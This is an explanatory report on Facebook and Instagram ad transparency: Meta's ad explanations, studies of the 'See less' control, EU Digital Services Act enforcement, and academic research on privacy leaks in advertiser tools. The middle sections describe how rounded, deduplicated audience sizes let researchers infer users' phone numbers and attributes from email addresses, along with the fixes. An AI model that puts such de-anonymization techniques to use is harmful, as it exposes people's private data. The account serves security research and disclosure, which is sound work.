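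In February 2023, Meta began to explain its own part in choosing who saw an ad. Pavón (2023) announced in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* that users would see topics summarizing how their activity on and off Meta's services might inform its machine-learning models. Meta launched these explanations on Facebook and extended them to Instagram's main feed that October, then to Stories in 2024 and Reels in 2025.

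*Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* (Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, 2023), written from inside Meta, describes why such explanations are hard to produce. The models use extremely complex data and connect activity to ads in ways people don't find intuitive. The ad system also chains several models together, and the explanation has to appear within a second or two. A list of topics is readable partly because it leaves out most of this complexity.

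According to Benzaamia and colleagues, the 2023 redesign separated the advertiser's choices from Meta's inferences, which earlier versions had blurred together, but it replaced some details with broad topics and gave less information about where the data came from. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Burgess, Carah and colleagues, 2024), which used data from Australia, also found that the explanations did not always match how the system worked.

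### When the advertiser chooses almost nothing

The 2018 tests compared an explanation with the advertiser's targeting choices, which assumes that the advertiser had made such choices. Meta has since introduced Advantage+ audience, which uses AI to find suitable users without requiring the advertiser to list interests or demographics. It relies on past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar people. If an advertiser sets only a country and a minimum age, "adults in the United States" fully describes her choices but hardly explains why one adult saw the ad and another didn't.

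In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) looked for signs of this problem in 3,868 Facebook ads they collected from 201 people in early 2024. They picked out the ads for local businesses and events, where a user would expect a local reason. For 67% of these ads, the explanation contained only generic information, such as age, gender, language and the United States as a location. Another 17% cited an interest, and 16% cited an activity, such as a visit to the advertiser's website.

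Advantage+ would produce this pattern, but Meta doesn't disclose which ads use it, so Castleman and Korolova could not confirm the cause. Facebook might instead have left out a location the advertiser had set, as it left out attributes in 2018. Only an experiment with the researchers' own ads could distinguish between these two possible causes.

The same study tested a control called "See less". Facebook promised users who chose it for a topic that "you won't get as many ads about that topic". Castleman and Korolova assigned people to one of two topics, parenting or body weight, and asked a random half of each group to use the control. They scored each ad for its relevance to the topic and averaged the scores:

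| Topic and group | Related ads before | Related ads at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, used "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did nothing | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, used "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, did nothing | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and the authors call the control ineffective. That is a little strong, because in both topics the people who used "See less" saw fewer related ads afterward than those who didn't. Only 46 and 28 people used it, with seven or eight ads per person in each round, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Weight-related ads may have increased because the researchers had asked most of that group to visit the websites of companies such as Noom and WeightWatchers. Still, people who asked for fewer dieting ads and got three times as many would have reason to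 feel misled.

The control blocked advertisers from targeting a user by her interest in the topic, so there was much less for it to block when an advertiser selected no interests and let Meta choose the audience.

### The European Union's disclosure rules

The EU's Digital Services Act has fully applied to online platforms since February 2024. Article 26 requires them to give each user "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who would see an ad. This wording isn't limited to the advertiser's choices, so it should also cover the platform's role in selecting the audience. Under Article 39, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also keep a public repository of their ads. It must include the main parameters used to target particular groups and, where relevant, those used to exclude them, which Facebook's explanations omitted in 2018.

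Benzaamia and colleagues compared how four services carried out these duties, using explanations that German volunteers received between September 2024 and March 2025. They called an explanation precise if it gave a specific value, such as "aged 18–24", rather than "your age". 98.6% of Facebook's reasons and 99.6% of Instagram's were precise, compared with 76.8% on X and about 1% on YouTube.

Meta's explanations were still incomplete despite their high scores. About 89% of the Facebook reasons concerned demographics, time or place, which are easy to state precisely but often explain little. For uploaded lists, Meta did not reveal whether the advertiser had used an email address, a name or a phone number. Benzaamia and colleagues did not run their own ads on Facebook, so they couldn't repeat the 2018 comparison between what an advertiser selected and what users learned.

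They ran an experiment on YouTube, where they made the same searches from four new profiles. Eleven ads appeared for all four. For the profile with personalization and search history switched on, the explanations listed its search terms as a reason for showing the ads. For the other three, they listed only the time of day and the profile's general location.

Meta's public Ad Library disclosed less than its ad explanations did. It showed age, gender and location but not interests, uploaded lists or look-alike audiences. Benzaamia and colleagues found only 181 of 351 Facebook ads there, but 399 of 438 Instagram ads. For the ads they found, the age and gender always matched what the user had seen. They concluded that none of the repositories they examined met the law's requirements, though this is their interpretation and not a ruling against Meta.

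Regulators have so far acted mainly on other companies' ad repositories. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists an unreliable and insufficiently transparent ad repository among the three violations. The same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok, which agreed to publish advertisers' targeting criteria and aggregate data on the people reached, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*.

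In July 2026 the Commission approved X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, Executive Digest reported in *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X and its owner, Elon Musk, were meanwhile asking an EU court to annul the December decision. In September the US government applied to join the case on their side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026).

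The Commission also made findings against Meta on other subjects in 2026. One in July concerned addictive design, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). On 3 December, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Among other remedies, it suggested that Meta verify its advertisers' identities.

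## How audience sizes revealed phone numbers

The most basic statistic Facebook gave advertisers was the size of an audience, which it rounded to avoid revealing anything about any one person. In experiments that began in early 2017, Venkatadri and colleagues found that someone who knew only a person's email address could still use audience sizes to work out that person's phone number. Facebook fixed the flaw in December 2017.

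### Rounding, and counting each person once

Two ordinary features of the advertising system combined to cause the leak.

Facebook rounded audience sizes in fixed steps. The researchers recorded the potential reach of more than 58,000 combinations of uploaded lists and attributes, and saw only multiples of 10 up to 1,000, multiples of 100 up to 10,000, and larger steps above that. When they requested the size of the same audience 1,000 times in a row, they got the same figure every time, and adding people to a list never lowered the figure.

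Facebook also removed duplicates. When the researchers uploaded the email addresses and phone numbers of 50 friends and relatives, Facebook reported an audience of 50, not 100. Advertisers want this count, but to produce it Facebook has to check which email addresses and phone numbers belong to the same account, which the advertiser may not know.

Rounding an audience's size hides the addition of one person unless that person moves the size across a rounding threshold. Suppose Facebook rounds to the nearest ten, and an audience built from phone numbers contains 814 people, which Facebook reports as 810. The advertiser then adds an email address that she knows belongs to an active user. If the user wasn't already in the audience, it grows to 815 and Facebook reports 820. If the reported size stays at 810, the user was already in the audience, so one of the phone numbers must be his.

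A single answer shows only that the victim's number is somewhere on a long list. But an attacker who chooses the lists well can learn one digit at a time, for instance by asking whether the third digit is a 6. A seven-digit number has ten million possible values, but 70 yes-or-no questions (ten for each digit) are enough to identify it. For the phone-number test, the researchers used Facebook's figure for the overlap between two audiences, which is rounded more coarsely but still jumps at certain thresholds. That figure also counted every matched account, so even people who rarely used Facebook were exposed.

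### Three tests on volunteers

The team tested the method on friends and relatives who volunteered. It bought no ads and did not interact with the volunteers' accounts, and nothing on Facebook would have alerted a victim.

In one test, the researchers put Facebook's tracking pixel on a page of their own and asked 20 of 40 volunteers to visit it. Using only email addresses and audience sizes, they identified all 20 people who had not visited the page and 18 of the 20 who had. The other two visitors had browser extensions that blocked the pixel, so Facebook did not record their visits.

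In another test, the team tried to find 22 people's phone numbers from their email addresses. It succeeded for all 8 volunteers in France and 11 of the 14 in the Boston area. One of the other three had never given Facebook a phone number. The remaining two had given several, so more than one digit seemed to fit the same position. The French result is more impressive because the team searched all 200 million possible mobile numbers there, but only two area codes in Boston. Preparing the lists took up to a week for France, but the researchers could reuse them for any number of people, and each successful search then took under 20 minutes.

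The most powerful version of the attack started with no names or email addresses. Fourteen volunteers visited a web page, and the researchers tried to recover all their phone numbers. The method could not work on four of them: two blocked the pixel, one was not active on Facebook every day, and one had no number on the account. It found the numbers of nine of the other ten and failed on the tenth, again because that person had given Facebook several numbers. A website's owner could have done the same to anonymous visitors in about an hour.

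These groups are small, but every failure had a cause outside the method, such as a blocked pixel or a missing number. The possible harm went beyond unwanted calls. Mislove pointed out in Northeastern University's *He found a privacy breach* that criminals can take over a victim's phone account and get the codes that protect other accounts. Venkatadri and colleagues also worried that governments could identify online critics, and that people could be identified as visitors to sites they would be embarrassed to be linked to.

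### Why blurring the figures was not enough

Rounding audience sizes in steps of 1,000 instead of 10 wouldn't stop the attack. An attacker would need more filler records to reach the point where one more person changes the rounded size. Raising the minimum audience size has the same weakness. Facebook's minimum of 20 didn't prevent the attack because it applied only to running ads. Facebook still built smaller audiences and let advertisers combine them with larger ones.

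Random noise protects better than rounding, though not by much if an attacker can repeat the query. Suppose Facebook stops rounding and instead adds a random whole number from 0 to 19 to each answer. An audience of 814 then gives answers from 814 to 833, and one of 815 gives answers from 815 to 834. Only an answer of 814 or 834 reveals which size is correct, and each query has a 1 in 20 chance of producing such an answer. After 45 queries of each audience, the chance of having seen neither is 0.95 to the power of 90, or about 1%.

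By early 2018, Facebook was adding noise to potential reach before rounding it. Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues discovered this when adding three phone numbers to a list of 77 lowered the reach from 70 to 50 (*Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, 2019). The noise depended on the contents of the list, so repeating a query produced the same answer. But the team could change a list in ways that altered the noise and kept the audience the same. They collected 1,225 readings this way in about 20 minutes and compared how often each value came up.

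An attacker can get around limits on queries, or software that looks for suspicious ones, by spreading the work across many accounts. Steve Weis, a former Facebook engineer who was involved in the company's response, agreed with the researchers about this. In his 2019 talk, *Addressing Privacy Risks of Targeted Advertising*, he added that honest advertisers also create large numbers of odd-looking audiences. Restricting the feature to big spenders would shut out the small businesses that rely on it most.

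Differential privacy, a method that adds enough noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person, might resist the attack. But the limit weakens with each query, and an advertiser can open new accounts to keep making queries. Weis thought the available tools weren't ready for a system whose data changed constantly and whose attackers could supply some of that data.

### Counting people twice, or showing no figure

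Venkatadri and colleagues proposed changing how Facebook counted users while keeping its rounding the same. Facebook would remove duplicates only within each type of PII. Two copies of an email address would count once, but an email address and a phone number in separate rows would count as two people, even if both belonged to the same user. If one row contained both, Facebook would use only the type that came first in a fixed order. An ordinary customer list, with one row per person, would still give the right total.

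The researchers proved that this closes the leak. Take a person whose email address, x, the attacker knows, and a phone number, y, that belongs to some Facebook user. For any uploaded list L with reported size s(L):

Pr(phone = y | email = x, s(L)) = Pr(phone = y | email = x)

Seeing the size doesn't change the attacker's estimate. The proof compares the case where y is this person's number with the case where it is someone else's. If x and y are in separate rows, they add two to the count in both cases. If they share a row, Facebook ignores one of them in both cases. Either way, the size is the same in both cases. The result also holds when an advertiser combines lists or subtracts one from another.

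Even where the theorem holds, audience sizes would reveal whether a given phone number belongs to any account. Weis regarded that as a leak, since Facebook offered no other way to look it up. When researchers later reported a way to check, Facebook's security team called it "extremely low risk". The guarantee is also weaker for identifiers made of several parts. If only one person in the world has a certain name, an attacker could try the name with different birth dates and see which combination matched. The theorem covers only links between identifiers, so it does not protect attributes such as gender or income.

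Facebook adopted a stricter version. It stopped showing sizes for audiences built from more than one type of PII, and for combinations of audiences built from different types. This blocks the same inference and is probably simpler to implement, but an advertiser with a mixed list gets no estimate. Weis called it a stopgap and said even this narrow change would lead hundreds of customers to ask why their estimates had stopped working.

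Weis nevertheless thought withholding the audience size was better than the researchers' proposal, because "overstating audience size is worse for advertisers." Facebook had already got into trouble for overestimating its video audience, and he thought it might be sued if it knowingly counted people twice. The researchers had already argued that rounded figures are inaccurate too, and that their method would not affect lists with one type of PII. But rounding an audience of 5,000 to the nearest hundred changes it by at most 1%, while counting everyone by both email and phone doubles it. Weis has the better argument for mixed lists, which are the only ones where the two fixes differ.

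Accounts differ on how long Facebook knew about the flaw before fixing it. The security company Sophos reported that the researchers told Facebook at the end of May 2017 and that Facebook fixed the flaw on 22 December, almost seven months later. Weis dates the disclosure to December, and The Daily Beast reported that Facebook did too. The paper thanks two people at CNIL, the French data protection authority, for helping to bring the problem to Facebook's attention, which would fit an earlier disclosure that got a slow response. Facebook said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It paid the team a $5,000 bounty, and the $60,000 grant to Gummadi and Mislove followed later in 2018.

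### The same edge, used for attributes

In March 2018 the researchers reported a second leak. MarTech's *Facebook will no longer show audience reach estimates for Custom Audiences* lists Venkatadri and Elena Lucherini as the team's researchers and Mislove and Gummadi as faculty advisors.

The attack again relied on an audience whose size was at the edge of a rounding step. An advertiser could add one person's email address to a list and then narrow the audience to women. If the potential reach rose with the extra person, Facebook had classified that person as a woman. The advertiser could repeat this for any of about 1,200 attributes. The December fix did not prevent this, because the attack needed only one type of PII. The attributes included the data-broker ones missing from users' own Ad Preferences pages, so a stranger could have learned things about a user that Facebook would not show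 that user.

The team reported the problem in the same week as the Cambridge Analytica revelations. On Friday 23 March, Facebook suspended potential reach for every campaign that used a custom audience. It again said it had found no sign of abuse, though MarTech noted that it wasn't clear how Facebook could tell.

Attributes are harder to protect than phone numbers because each is a single yes or no. An attacker needs dozens of correct answers to recover a phone number, so slowing the queries or making some answers wrong at least hinders the attack. Weis said that Facebook had to decide which attributes were too sensitive to allow, and that such decisions depend on fine distinctions. For example, an interest in cancer charities is harmless, while an interest in cancer therapies may not be.

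Like potential reach, Facebook's Audience Insights tool could expose a single person. It described the people in an audience using more than 2,000 categories, and Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018) found in *Facebook's Advertising Platform* that it worked even on an audience of one. With their friends' consent, they used it to learn details such as the friends' income, home value and age to within a year. A minimum audience size was an adequate fix in this case. Facebook paid a $2,000 bounty and restricted the tool to audiences of at least 20.

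Facebook began restoring reach estimates for custom audiences in 2019, starting with randomly chosen advertisers. According to AdExchanger's *Facebook Is Reinstating Reach Estimates In Custom Audiences*, the company had worked with the researchers on three safeguards: more complex rounding, better detection of misuse, and limits on how many audiences and automated queries each account could have. The researchers had already judged detection and query limits insufficient by themselves, so the protection depends largely on the new rounding. Facebook did not publish how the rounding worked. Weis, who had left the company by then, said he had no idea what the protections were.

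### Phone numbers given for account security

The leak could expose only numbers that Facebook had connected to an account. In the 2019 follow-up, which Gummadi did not co-author, Venkatadri, Lucherini, Mislove and Piotr Sapiezynski investigated where those numbers came from. They took new phone numbers and email addresses that matched no Facebook user, gave them to Facebook in different ways, and used potential reach to check daily whether advertisers could use them for targeting.

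Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues tested seven sources of contact details and found that Facebook used five for advertising, including phone numbers given to its Messenger app. They did not find that it used numbers given to WhatsApp or contact details uploaded by advertisers. Advertisers could use a number added for two-factor authentication (a login code sent by text message) after 22 days. A number and an email address added for alerts about unfamiliar logins became available to advertisers after 17 days. The researchers had set every relevant privacy control to its strictest option.

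The fifth source was other people's address books. When someone uploaded a contact entry with one researcher's name, email address and a new phone number, advertisers could reach him through that number within 36 days. The number did not appear on his profile or in the copy of his data that Facebook let him download. The team tried each route only once or twice, on its own accounts, so the study shows that Facebook used numbers from these sources for ad targeting, but not how consistently. As a further check, the researchers ran ads aimed at the numbers. Those for the security numbers and the address-book number arrived, but those for numbers added to a profile or to Messenger did not, perhaps only because they lost the ad auctions.

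A reporter repeated the experiment for Gizmodo's *Facebook Is Giving Advertisers Access to Your Shadow Contact Information*. She targeted an ad at Mislove's office landline number, which he had never given to Facebook, and he saw the ad within hours. Facebook had denied this practice to her a year earlier, but this time it did not dispute the findings. A spokesperson said that "people own their address books", so someone may be unable to control contact details that another person uploads. This is a reasonable argument against letting Mislove edit a colleague's address book, but it doesn't justify letting advertisers use the entry. Users also couldn't discover the practice from the ads they received, because Facebook didn't say in its ad explanations which contact detail an advertiser had used.

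In July 2019 the US government filed a privacy complaint against Facebook that covered phone numbers collected for security. The complaint, quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*, alleged that between November 2015 and March 2018 Facebook asked for the numbers without effectively disclosing that it would also use them for advertising. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the whole case, most of which concerned other matters. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

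Part IV of the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), the version that took effect after a judge approved the settlement, forbids Facebook to use security phone numbers for ads, but only numbers that it obtained before the order's effective date and that its own records identify as given for security. Facebook may still use such a number if it also obtained it separately, in a way that complies with the rest of the order. The EFF, a digital rights group, counted this term among the settlement's few concrete wins but described it more broadly, as covering numbers provided for any security feature.

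For phone numbers collected for security since 2020, the main protection is a general ban on misrepresenting how Facebook uses personal information. This would prevent a repeat of the alleged deception, but it doesn't forbid Facebook from using the numbers for advertising if it is open about doing so. Part IV also doesn't address numbers from other people's address books.

### What advertisers can learn from results

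More recent research has turned from audience sizes to how people respond to ads. Li's *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (2026) considers ads that people can publicly like or comment on. If a named user comments on an ad shown only to people with a certain interest, the advertiser gets evidence that the user has that interest. One comment is weak evidence, but an advertiser can gather more by running many campaigns with different audiences.

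Li tested this on simulated users. After 160 campaigns, the best attacks had about a 64% chance of ranking a random person with the sensitive trait above a random person without it, compared with 50% for guessing. These attacks were far less accurate than those of 2017 and 2018, and their accuracy on real users would depend on how often people respond to ads. The signal disappeared when the simulated platform reported only totals, not names.

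Totals can still reveal facts about a group. In *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025), Hogan, Chator and colleagues prove that any advertising system that is even minimally useful must leak some information about its audiences. In their example, a company advertises meal kits with two pictures, one of which includes a toddler. If the ad with the toddler sells better, the company learns that its audience probably contains many parents. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it is designed to hide individuals while allowing conclusions about groups. The company only needs a larger campaign to learn the same thing.

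This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, which shows that the link between one person's email address and phone number is protected. But facts about a custom audience can still reveal information about individuals, because the advertiser who uploaded the list knows who is on it. If she learns that most of them are parents, she knows that each one is probably a parent.
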